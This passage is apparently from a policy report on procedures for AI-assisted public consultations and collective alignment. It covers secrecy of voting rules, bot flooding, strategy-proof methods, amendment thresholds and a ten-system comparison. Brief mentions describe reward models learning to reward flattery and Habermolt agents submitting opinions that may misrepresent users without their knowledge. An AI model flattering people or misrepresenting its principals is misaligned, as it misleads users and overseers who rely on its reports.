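An operator might conclude that it should keep its rule secret, because P1 and P2 could not have planned their cycle without knowing that the council used the Schulze method and how it broke ties. The UK's transparency standard addresses the same general concern by letting departments leave out details that would help people game a tool.

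A secret rule is rarely equally secret from everyone, though. Staff and consultants who worked on earlier consultations know it, and a residents' association that takes part every year can infer a good deal about it from past results. First-time participants are the least likely to know it.

Boston assigned school places by Immediate Acceptance until the mid-2000s. In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008), Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez describe a parents' group that met to share tactics for ranking schools. In their model, families who understand the rule gain at the expense of families who rank schools honestly. Boston's rule wasn't secret, but many families didn't know how to use it. Hiding the rule would probably have made that inequality worse. Boston dealt with the problem by changing the rule.

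Secrecy also gives the operator more freedom to cheat. If nobody outside the council knows the tie-break rule, an official can choose one after seeing the count, which is an easier way to get permanent closure than persuading two residents to lie. Hiding the rule would also do little to hinder the vaping bots or an exaggerating P1. The case for secrecy is strong only for information that is mainly useful for getting round a safeguard, such as the exact thresholds of a bot filter.

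### What to release and when

The council can keep its rule public and still deny P1 and P2 the information they most need by controlling when it releases everything else.

| Information | When to release it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule and method of breaking ties | before the consultation opens | nobody can choose them to suit the result |
| Prompts | a hash before it opens, the text after it closes | residents can't rehearse their wording |
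| Random seed and tie-break lottery | draw them after the inputs are final | nobody can plan around the draw |
| Other people's responses and running totals | after everyone has confirmed their ranking | a false ranking becomes a gamble |
| Kinds of response the council will remove | before it opens | people know what is allowed |
| Filter thresholds and IP addresses | to the auditor only | senders can't adjust to them |
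| Number of responses removed, and the totals with and without them | with the result | readers can see how much the filter mattered |

Delaying the release of the prompts works best the first time the council uses them. If it uses the same prompts next year, P1 will have had months to practise, so the council should change them or assume that people know them. A short delay also disadvantages honest residents, because they can't object to a slanted prompt until after they have written.

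Sealing the responses has a bigger drawback, because people often improve their views by hearing others'. P1 might settle for a trial after reading why P4 needs wider pavements. Polis couldn't run with sealed responses, because its participants vote on each other's statements. In the Habermas Machine's critique round, participants also learn something about the group, since everyone sees the first winning statement before ranking the revisions. A reasonable compromise is to let people discuss openly and then rank the final statements by secret ballot. The council's staff shouldn't see those rankings before voting closes either, or one of them could tell P1 how the vote is going.

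Identity checks address flooding, which sealed rankings do not prevent. The department that ran Ireland's consultation on vaping could not identify any response as fraudulent because it did not collect identifying information (The Irish Times, *vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told*, 2024). For a consultation about one town, the council could post a code to each household and accept one response per code. That would stop most bots, but households with several adults would need several codes. It would also exclude people who work on the high street and live elsewhere, unless the council gave codes to employers too.

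Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that any measure against bots also makes it harder for genuine people to respond, as Bot Mutiny reports. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* notes researchers' concern that local councils without specialist screening might not notice a covert campaign. Identity checks do not stop a company from paying real people to respond, as the Irish government was told a vaping firm had done. Maani and Gilmore recommend asking respondents to declare payments and business interests, which would at least require anyone hiding them to lie explicitly.

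### Rules under which honesty always pays

The council could instead remove the incentive to lie by choosing a strategy-proof rule, such as drawing a resident at random and publishing that person's first choice. A resident's ranking then matters only if the council draws that resident, so nobody can gain by misreporting. But the weekend trial, which beats both alternatives head to head, would win only 40% of the time, and wider pavements, which only P4 puts first, would win 20% of the time.

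When the choices fall along a line, the median, or middle answer, is a better option. Suppose the council asks how many days a week to close the street. P1 and P2 answer seven, P3 and P5 answer two, and P4 answers none. The median is two, which is the weekend trial. P3 can't change that by answering zero. Under the average, the same lie would pull the result from 3.6 days down to 3.2, closer to what P3 wants.

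The median is strategy-proof as long as the question has a single scale and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. On that scale, P4's answer is "none", which leaves out the request for wider pavements that was P4's reason for writing in.

Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that when developers train a model on several people's preferences using existing methods, one person who misreports can pull the model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group. But they also prove that any fully strategy-proof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting, can in the worst case do $k$ times worse than the best possible result for $k$ people. Five people might then get only a fifth of the benefit they could have had if everyone had reported honestly.

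Their own method takes a cautious median of what the model learns from each person. It is only approximately strategy-proof, and it approaches the best result as the number of people and the amount of data grow, provided the data cover the relevant choices well enough. This looks promising for training a chatbot on thousands of people's preferences, but five residents are too few to benefit from it. For them, using a secret ranking and breaking ties by lottery would discourage most lies while still selecting the statement that a majority prefers to each of the others.

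## Revising the procedure itself

P5 complained about one ranking, and the council could settle the matter by asking P5. P4 might instead complain that the council prompts the model for points of agreement, so the drafts tend to leave out needs that only one resident has. The model followed that prompt, so P4 would be objecting to the rule. Changing the rule would affect everyone in every later consultation.

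A reviewer can have full power over results and none over rules. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, makes binding decisions on individual posts but can only advise on policy, as Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Democratic AI is Possible*. A council that wants people to be able to change its rules has to settle five things in advance:

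| Decision | A workable answer | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | any resident, the auditor or staff, with a published reply to each proposal | officials ignoring faults that suit them |
| Who decides | a panel of five residents drawn by lot | staff judging their own work |
| By what threshold | four votes out of five | a bare majority rewriting the rule to suit itself |
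| When the change takes effect | from the next consultation | changes aimed at responses that officials have already read |
| Whether past results reopen | only if the council broke a standard it had announced | endless recounts |

### New models and edited prompts

A council that would always announce a switch from the Schulze method to the Borda count might not think to announce a new model version, though either change can alter the winner. In a simulated election, a new drafting model changes which statements can win, and a new prediction model changes the votes. The Habermas Machine's two models had special training, but Tessler and colleagues note that someone could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots. In such a system, editing one sentence of a prompt could change the predicted ranking for every resident.

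The council should therefore give notice of both kinds of change. The notice should show the old and new prompts side by side and give the exact model versions, the reason for the change and the date it takes effect. It should also report comparison runs. There seems to be no established standard for these, but an auditor could do them like this:

1. Take the stored opinions from 40 past consultations.
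2. Run the old procedure twice on each set, and count how often both runs support the same policy. Suppose they do in 36 cases.
3. Run the new procedure once on each set and compare it with the first old run. Suppose they agree in 28 cases.
4. Compare both models' predicted rankings with the rankings that residents confirmed.

When repeated, the old procedure gave different results in four cases, so chance probably explains about four of the 12 differences in step 3, and the new model probably explains the other eight. Those eight results could be better or worse than the old ones, which is why step 4 matters. Suppose the new model predicts 90% of residents' choices correctly, up from 85%, but only 70% for people writing in a second language, down from 80%. The panel should decide whether to accept that trade-off, rather than officials alone.

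Fixing a typo in a prompt hardly needs a panel vote, but it needs the same runs, because the person who makes an edit is a poor judge of whether it matters. The council must also do the runs while the old model is still available. If the company might withdraw a model during a consultation, the council should name a fallback in the file it hashes beforehand and, if it has to switch, run every opinion through the fallback.

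### By what rule to choose the rule

The panel votes on changes, but someone had to choose the panel's voting rule. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1962 that if people vote on how to vote, they need a rule for that vote too, and so on without end.

In the earlier example, the 23 voters' ballots elect Y under the Schulze method, Z under the Borda count and X under instant runoff. Suppose the voters know this and have to choose one of the three rules. Each voter will rank the rules by the options they elect, so whichever of the three rules they use to make the choice will win.

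Considering one replacement at a time can lead back to the original procedure. A majority of 12 to 11 would replace the Schulze method with instant runoff, 15 to 8 would replace instant runoff with the Borda count, and 13 to 10 would bring back the Schulze method. On the blockchain Cardano, a vote can already change the conditions for approving later votes. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) lists as an open question whether repeated amendments there eventually stabilize or keep cycling.

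Buchanan and Tullock's answer relied on everyone's consent, which gives each person a veto. A council can point to an outside authority, since voters elected it and the law gives it powers, but that works only until residents object to how it uses those powers. Two other answers try to avoid both vetoes and outside authority. One looks for rules that their own users would not vote to replace, and the other starts from principles that everyone accepts.

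### Rules that survive their own vote

Semih Koray showed in 2000 that a very strict version of the first answer fails. According to the summary in Gafni's *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), when there are at least three options, a dictatorship is the only rule that treats the options alike, respects unanimous choices and chooses itself whatever people's preferences are.

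Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, which a journal published in 2004, ask for less. In their model, a group votes on yes-or-no proposals, and a change passes if at least $s$ people support it. They choose $s$ before they know what the proposals will be. Person $i$ knows only the probability $p_i$ that they will support a change, and wants the best chance of getting their way. If $P_i(k)$ is the probability that exactly $k$ of the others support the change, that chance is

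$$U_i(s) = p_i \sum_{k=s-1}^{n-1} P_i(k) + (1-p_i)\sum_{k=0}^{s-1} P_i(k)$$

The first part covers changes that $i$ supports and that pass, and the second covers changes that $i$ opposes and that fail. A threshold $s$ is self-stable if there is no other threshold that at least $s$ people prefer to it.

If everyone has the same $p_i$ and the group has an odd number of members, simple majority is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even if they all dislike change, because each member is more likely to be in the majority than in the minority.

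Panels with mixed views can be less stable. Suppose three of the council's panel members each have a 1/2 chance of supporting a change, a cautious member has a 3/8 chance and a very cautious one has a 3/16 chance. Barbera and Jackson use these probabilities in an example, and their formula gives each member's chance of getting their way:

| Votes needed | Each of the first three | Cautious member | Very cautious member |
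|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 43.8% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 60.5% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 68.4% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 63.4% | 82.1% |

No threshold lasts, because enough members always want to change it. If changes need three votes, the first three members vote to lower the threshold to two. The cautious pair then has enough votes to raise it back to three. If changes need four votes, four members prefer a threshold of three and can vote for it. Everyone wants to change a threshold of one or five.

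The remedy is to set a higher threshold for changing the voting rule than for making ordinary decisions. If this panel needs three votes for ordinary decisions and four to change that number, the number stays at three, because only three members want to lower it and only one wants to raise it. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing that rule, is stable in every group. The familiar combination of simple majority for ordinary decisions and two-thirds for changing the rule isn't always stable. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 people would vote to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority.

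California wrongly made it easier to change the voting threshold for school bonds than to pass a bond. School bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55%.

The model assumes equal votes, a fixed group and independent opinions. It also assumes that people act on tiny advantages. The first three panel members start the cycle to raise their chances from 67.8% to 68.0%, which real people might not bother to do. Barbera and Jackson do not claim that stable rules are good.

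Gafni drops the assumption of equal votes and finds that in one version of the model, only a dictatorship is sure to last. Gafni also doubts that a higher threshold for amendments offers much protection, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergencies under the ordinary threshold can make the higher one meaningless. For example, the council could leave the four-vote requirement in place and stop funding the panel.

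### Starting from agreed principles

Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *In the Beginning there were n Agents*, try to stop the regress with principles that people could accept before any vote:

- Every proposal either passes or fails.
- Extra support never makes a proposal fail.
- It doesn't matter who the supporters are.
- Two proposals that nobody could support together can't both pass.
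- The threshold starts as low as the other principles allow.

The fourth principle rules out thresholds of half or less, because two opposing halves could otherwise both win. The fifth then makes simple majority the starting rule.

People can later change the threshold, but the change has to pass under both the old threshold and the new one. Suppose ten people start with simple majority. Two want to keep it, two want to require more than 60%, and six want to require more than 80%. The six are a majority, but they can't impose the 80% threshold because they make up only 60% of the group. Eight people prefer 60% to simple majority, which is enough under both rules, so the group moves to 60%. Proposition 39 would have failed this test because it received 53.4% of the vote, less than the 55% threshold it introduced.

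This method assumes that each person has one favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. It also assumes a fixed membership, but each consultation brings in new people. Someone who thinks a group should start with unanimity can reject the fifth principle, and the group then has to argue again, this time about principles. Even if everyone accepts all five principles, these determine only how much support a yes-or-no proposal needs, so a group can't use them to choose between the Schulze method and the Borda count.

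Marie Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss proposed a method called Voting by Axioms that can deal with that choice. It ranks principles by priority and, for each set of ballots, picks the winner using the first principle that leaves only one possibility. Abramowitz and Mattei generalise the method and show that its decisions can violate the principles that produced them. For example, if a principle requires the council to use a particular rule every time, the council violates that principle by using the rule only when higher-priority principles don't settle the outcome.

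They also show that there may be no single rule that satisfies as many people as possible for every set of ballots. Suppose one panel member insists on the Schulze method, another on the Borda count, and a third wants the option that the fewest people rank last. For the 23 voters, that option is Z, which the Borda count also picks, so using the Borda count satisfies two members. With other ballots, the Schulze method would satisfy two. If the council switches between the methods to satisfy two members each time, it is using a third rule, which neither of the first two members accepts.

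### How much control participants have

A council also has to decide how much of its power over the procedure to give away. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework distinguishes six levels, by which parts of a decision the authority has handed over to a democratic process. They use rules on AI persuasion as their example. For the council's aggregator, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Who controls the prompt, model and voting rule |
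|---|---|
| 0 | Officials decide alone. |
| 1 | Residents advise when officials ask them to, and officials interpret the advice. |
| 2 | A residents' panel writes the exact change, which takes effect unless officials veto it by a process set in advance. |
| 3 | The panel's decision is binding if it is feasible. |
| 4 | Binding reviews start automatically, for instance whenever the council plans to change the model. |
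| 5 | Democratic bodies with checks on one another also decide when and how reviews happen. |

One aggregator can be at several levels at once. The council might keep spending at level 1, and put prompts at level 2 and model changes at level 4. It can also make a decision binding for a limited time, such as two years.

At Level 4, officials can no longer avoid a review by not calling one. Level 5 goes further but brings back the regress, because the people who use the amendment process can now amend that process.

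A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an authority to the decisions of uninformed or unrepresentative participants, so they assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to carry out the decisions, and public trust separately from the level. For example, a panel that has never seen comparison runs isn't ready to make binding decisions about models.

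### The US kidney allocation rule

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for offering donated organs to US patients, began reviewing its kidney rule in 2003. The old rule ranked patients mainly by how long they had waited, so kidneys that could last a long time often went to patients with much shorter life expectancies. The final round of public comment opened in September 2012, when 92,696 people were on the waiting list. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* describes the nine years of work before that, with public hearings, forums and more than 50 simulation runs.

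The committee in charge rejected several designs. One ranked patients by the extra years of life they could expect from a particular kidney, but a patient's place could change greatly from one offer to the next. Another gave priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The committee took this up in 2009 and dropped it after hearing in 2011 that it might break age discrimination law. The final proposal gave priority for the best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival. OPTN estimated that its changes would add 8,380 years of life annually.

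OPTN's board approved an amended version in June 2013, according to OPTN's *Important Policy Notice* (2013). In the notice, OPTN promised training and an alert before each of two phases, first updating patients' records and then using the new rule. The old rule stayed in force until 4 December 2014, as *Allocation of Indivisible Life* reports. Tessler and colleagues say that the process took 20 years, but by these dates it took about 11. If OPTN's estimate was right, patients lost about 12,000 years of life in just the 17 months between approval and the start of the new rule.

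Better software could have shortened the simulations, and an aggregator could have summarised the comments. These tools would have helped less with the hardest part, deciding which patients should wait longer so that others could live longer. The process is still slow. Work on OPTN's next major revision began in September 2020, according to its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update*, and the *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) says the work has been on hold since July 2025.

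OPTN has also had to decide whether a new rule should apply to the past. Some hospitals used a formula that could overestimate Black patients' kidney function, so these patients started to build up waiting time too late. OPTN banned such formulas in 2022, but the ban did not restore the time patients had already lost. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* records that the board approved a correction in December 2022. According to the American Kidney Fund, more than 21,000 people gained an average of just over a year and a half of waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes a study that linked the correction to more transplants among Black patients.

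Nobody could take back kidneys that surgeons had already transplanted, but the correction changed who would get later offers. The council could treat an old consultation the same way. If it has already built the weekend trial, it can leave the decision alone, publish a corrected statement and use that statement in its next decision about the street.

### Losers who want another vote

If the rules are easy to revise, P1 and P2 could respond to losing by proposing new ones until one delivers permanent closure. Barbera and Jackson's model suggests that this is less of a danger than it seems, as long as changing a rule takes at least as many votes as passing a proposal under it. Suppose a proposal needs four votes out of five and gets three. Its supporters would like to lower the threshold to three, but that change also needs at least four votes, and the two opponents have no reason to help.

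The protection disappears if a bare majority can change the rules. Talmon and Shapiro (2021) give the example of a three-fifths majority that can't meet a two-thirds requirement, so it votes to lower the requirement to three-fifths. Schulze notes that a high threshold for amendments also stops cycles. No majority among the 23 voters is larger than 15, and two-thirds would take 16, so they would keep whichever rule they started with.

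That rule might be a bad one, though. Talmon and Shapiro warn that rules which are too hard to change can lead to revolt, and in a consultation people can stop taking part. The people a model misreads will often be a minority, who can't win four votes out of five. When the auditor proves a fault against an announced standard, such as a minimum accuracy for every group, the council should have to fix it without a panel vote. The higher threshold can apply to matters of preference, such as the choice between the Schulze method and the Borda count.

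The council also needs to be able to stop considering objections at some point. When opponents of a later kidney revision objected shortly before it was due to start, OPTN (2021) reviewed their arguments and refused to delay any further. Applying new rules only to later consultations removes most of the incentive to keep pushing for changes, but P1 could still gain if the council plans to ask about the high street again next year. The panel should therefore vote on rule changes before the council announces its next questions, when P1 can't yet tell which rule would help.

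## Which existing systems meet the four requirements

None of the ten kinds of system compared here meets all four requirements. All ten fail on revision, because no operator has to answer an outsider who proposes a change to the procedure. They differ much more on explanation, challenge and audit.

### Polis and Anthropic's public constitution

Polis groups people who voted alike by turning each person's "agree", "disagree" and "pass" votes into a point on a two-dimensional map and then dividing up the map. To find common ground, an organiser can score each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees with it:

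$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose one group has 900 people and the other has 100. If 95% of the large group and 60% of the small one agree with a statement, 91.5% of participants support it, but it scores only 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60). A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74, so it ranks higher although fewer people agree with it. An organiser can explain this to the first statement's author by showing the two groups' percentages and multiplying them.

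The number of groups also affects the scores. Support from 90% of every group gives a score of 0.81 with two groups and 0.66 with four, so the organiser should publish how the software set the number of groups.

Polis is open-source, as Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) notes, but nobody can reproduce a result unless the organiser also releases the votes. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked 1,002 US adults to help choose rules for a chatbot built by Anthropic. They released the votes, without names, and the code for their calculations. Nobody outside the project seems to have published a rerun of the exercise.

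Much of the selection took place before anyone calculated a score. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot couldn't report anything. That was a fair reason in 2023, but it wouldn't apply to an AI agent that can send email. The website had a feedback form, but Huang and colleagues describe no way to get a removed statement reinstated.

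The researchers also had to decide how many public statements to keep. Anthropic's own list of rules, which it calls a constitution, contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They explain all these choices and acknowledge that each affects how well the final rules represent the public.

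In the last stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the rules, and its choices became training data for the chatbot. The public's rules shared about half their ideas with Anthropic's. The chatbot trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about equally well in maths and language. But the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either chatbot followed its rules, and they didn't specify how to resolve conflicts between rules. An auditor can therefore trace a statement from the votes to the rules, but can't trace its effect on the chatbot's behaviour.

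The constitution had no binding force. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. They place the exercise at Level 1, where the public only informs a decision, and suggest it could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had set criteria beforehand for accepting or rejecting the result. Participants can find out why a statement missed the cut-off, but not why Anthropic used only one of the statements that met it in its released models.

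Open votes are also less of a safeguard if an organiser has a language model write up a Polis map. A recount can't show whether the model described a group's views fairly, so each claim in the write-up needs a link to the statements and vote totals behind it.

### Community Notes

Community Notes also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors on the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. The core formula predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$:

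$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The two $f$ values place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from the ratings. The software chooses all these values to best fit the ratings. Under the basic rule described in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), it shows a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

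Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, raters form two camps with $f_u$ at 1 and −1, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.3 for everyone. If one camp unanimously finds a note helpful and the other unanimously doesn't, the best fit is $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = 0.5$, so X doesn't show the note. If 80% of each camp finds a note helpful, the best fit is $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$, so X shows it. The first note would fail even if its supporters outnumbered its opponents nine to one, because their viewpoint accounts for their support in the formula. The real software also shrinks these values somewhat, so that a few ratings don't have too much influence.

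X publishes both the code and the ratings. According to X's *Open-source code*, anyone who runs the code on those ratings should get the same scores and decisions as X, with tags that explain each decision. *Request a Note* (2025), an outside study, reports that 99.7% of its rerun results matched X's. This figure may overstate the agreement, because it includes notes that stayed at "needs more ratings", one of the three possible results. If only one note in ten had got past that stage, the mismatches could amount to 3% of those that had. Even so, no other system in this comparison has outside evidence this strong that the operator followed its announced rule.

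Public ratings also let outsiders study the rules. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) recalculated the scores for each week from June 2022 to May 2023 to find out how a new policy affected contributors' behaviour.

A rerun can't show whether the ratings were honest. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists defences that X has added to the core formula, such as detecting groups of people who rate together. The software also drops raters who keep disagreeing with the final decisions, which removes careless raters but could also remove honest dissenters.

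Someone who objects to a published note on Community Notes can rate it as unhelpful, and enough of these ratings can change the decision, but raters don't get a reply. Programmers can propose changes to the code, but a 2024 copy of X's *Documentation and source code powering Twitter's Community Notes* warns that X is more likely to accept edits to the documentation than changes to the code.

Developers can now also register AI programs that find posts and propose notes through an interface X provides. These programs affect which posts get notes and which wordings people can choose from, much as the drafting model does in the Habermas Machine. The ratings still determine whether X shows a note, so outsiders can check the decision the same way whether a person or a program wrote the note.

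### Training on preference data

When developers train a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers, each comparison is in effect a vote. In a very simple case, one vote's effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores that best fits these votes is $\ln(600/400)$, or 0.405. Removing one vote for A lowers the gap to 0.404.

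Raters see different answers to different questions, and the reward model generalises from all their comparisons. A rater who dislikes jokes in medical advice may therefore affect the scores of answers that no rater has seen. To measure one rater's effect, the developer would have to retrain both the reward model and the chatbot several times without that rater's comparisons, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

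The chatbot may not preserve the balance of opinion either. If its training rewards only high scores, it may give answer A almost every time, and a user would see no sign that 400 raters preferred B.

Developers have trouble interpreting the reward models themselves. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these models learn from millions of judgments and can pick up behaviours that nobody fully understands. The paper presents a method for turning a reward model into a list of readable criteria. Such a list could show that the model rewards flattery, but not which raters' judgments caused this.

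A rater could ask the company to correct a wrongly recorded comparison, though the correction probably wouldn't change how the chatbot behaves. A user can report a bad answer, but someone who thinks the raters as a group don't represent the public has no published result to dispute and normally no reviewer to complain to. Written rules for the chatbot would help, because people could point to a rule that an answer breaks or argue that a rule is wrong.

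### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI publishes rules of this kind in its Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

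A researcher or a model then drafted changes to the rules where participants and the model disagreed, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists these examples:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whichever party or politician it concerns | adopted | it clarified an existing rule |
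| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | not adopted | it risked the targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | deferred | it fitted OpenAI's earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

OpenAI did better than many public consultations by giving reasons for rejecting popular proposals. Its reason for refusing tailored political content is serious, and participants may not have considered it because they judged each answer separately. OpenAI could have told them about the risk and asked whether they still wanted the change.

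It did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody can be sure that the proposals reflect what participants meant. Participants had ranked answers rather than rules, and someone who ranks a campaign speech first because it is well written hasn't necessarily endorsed a rule about political content. The internal reviewers could overrule participants, who had no way to appeal.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, makes people's reasons easier to inspect. Participants gave each criterion for a good answer, such as citing real trials of universal basic income, a rating from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own criteria. OpenAI released the full set and a shorter "core" set of up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request.

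The scoring rule for the full set gives some individuals a lot of weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it. A criterion that its author rated 10 therefore scores the same as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2.

The core set has the opposite weakness. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the chatbot should stick to economics and leave out moral commentary unless the user requested it. Others were that it should discuss the effects on women. The core set includes gender equality but not the criterion about sticking to economics. Readers can find out what the core set left out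 because the full set is public.

These criteria don't bind OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change to the rules, that staff from across the company approve the final version, and that public feedback is one of several inputs. OpenAI also released tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec. Huang and colleagues had no such tests for their constitution.

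### Habermolt

A Habermolt agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views before it writes opinions and ranks statements for them. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information to represent the user. It may also add its own candidate statement. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something.

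The platform inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, where it stays until the agents reconsider. This placement can decide the result, although Low and colleagues call it an unbiased starting position. Suppose three agents have ranked the statements A B C, B C A and C A B, which forms a cycle. A fourth agent joins, adds statement D and ranks it first. If the platform puts D second in the other three rankings, D beats every other statement by 3 to 1, even though none of the first three agents has considered it.

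Habermolt's users have unusually strong powers to challenge a result. They can edit their agent's notes, opinion or ranking at any time, and the platform recounts at once, so they don't have to convince an official that the agent made a mistake. If P5 had used Habermolt, they could have moved the weekend trial to first place and seen the result change.

But few people use these powers. Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but an agent can take part without its user's knowledge, so many probably never looked at what theirs had submitted. The platform emails users weekly about the action by their agent that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

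Correcting the agent's notes also doesn't change its old opinions in other discussions, so the user has to find and fix each one. The platform can't distinguish between a user who is correcting a mistake and one who has changed their mind.

### How each system does on the four tests

The ratings in the table reflect what operators do in practice, according to their own documentation where it exists. "Partly" means a system meets some of the requirement but leaves out a step that could affect the result.

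| System | Explanation | Challenge | Audit | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt summary | Fail: there is no count to show anyone | Fail: the method includes no review | Partly: an auditor can compare the text with the responses, but there are no steps in between to check | Fail: the operator alone edits the prompt |
| Habermas Machine (2024 experiments) | Partly: participants ranked the finalists, but didn't see their predicted rankings | Partly: critiques led to a new vote, but nobody answered individual complaints | Partly: recorded rankings allow a recount, but only participants can confirm the predictions | Fail: the researchers set the procedure |
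| Generative social choice | Partly: the method matches each person to a statement, but by predicted scores | Fail: people's ratings of the slate could not change it | Partly: an auditor can check the matching, but can't rule out that the model missed a better statement | Fail: the researchers set the procedure |
| Government theme classifiers | Partly: reports list the themes, but respondents don't normally learn how the tool labelled them | Fail: officials can correct labels, but respondents have no set way to ask them to | Partly: UK teams published code or test results, but Canada didn't publish its prompts | Fail: officials decide on changes |
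| Polis | Pass: people can compare their own votes with each group's totals | Partly: people can add statements, but moderators decide which ones appear | Partly: the code is open, but organisers choose whether to release the votes | Fail: anyone can change a copy of the code, but organisers needn't respond |
| Community Notes | Pass: public scores show which threshold a note missed | Partly: new ratings can change a decision, but don't get a reply | Pass: outsiders have rerun the code on the public ratings | Fail: outsiders can propose changes, but X needn't respond |
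| Training on preference data | Fail: nothing links an answer to the raters who influenced it | Fail: nobody reviews the combined result | Fail: outsiders normally have neither the comparisons nor the reward model | Fail: the developer decides |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Pass: the scores and the cut-off show why a statement lost | Fail: participants could not appeal against removal or rewording | Partly: outsiders can recalculate the scores, but can't check that the chatbot follows the rules | Fail: the researchers set the procedure |
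| OpenAI's collective alignment | Partly: OpenAI gave reasons for its decisions, but participants can't trace how their rankings led to proposals | Fail: participants didn't see the final proposals and could not appeal | Partly: the participants' data are public, but the internal review is not | Fail: the public can comment, but staff decide |
| Habermolt | Partly: users see their agent's opinion and ranking, but not what led to them | Pass: users can change both, and the platform recounts | Partly: rankings allow a recount, but outside agents may use unknown models and prompts | Fail: users can edit their own input, but not the rules |

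Some of these grades are debatable. Community Notes passes the explanation requirement because anyone can look up a note's scores, but most people would struggle to interpret a position on a scale that software inferred from ratings.

### Whether a separate vote makes the difference

Systems with a separate, explicit vote seem to do better. In six of the ten, a published rule picks the result from people's votes, their agents' rankings or a model's predictions of their preferences. Four of those six (Polis, Community Notes, Collective Constitutional AI and Habermolt) pass at least one test. The four systems without such a rule (single-prompt summaries, theme classifiers, preference training and OpenAI's exercise) pass none. This is weak evidence, because there are only ten systems and the grades depend on judgment. Operators that hold an explicit vote also tend to publish more, so it is hard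 to tell whether the vote or the openness makes the difference.

Preference training is the clearest counterexample. It starts with millions of explicit votes but meets none of the four requirements, because the developer uses the votes to train a model instead of counting them. Participants in OpenAI's exercise also ranked answers, but the reviewers did not have to follow the rankings.

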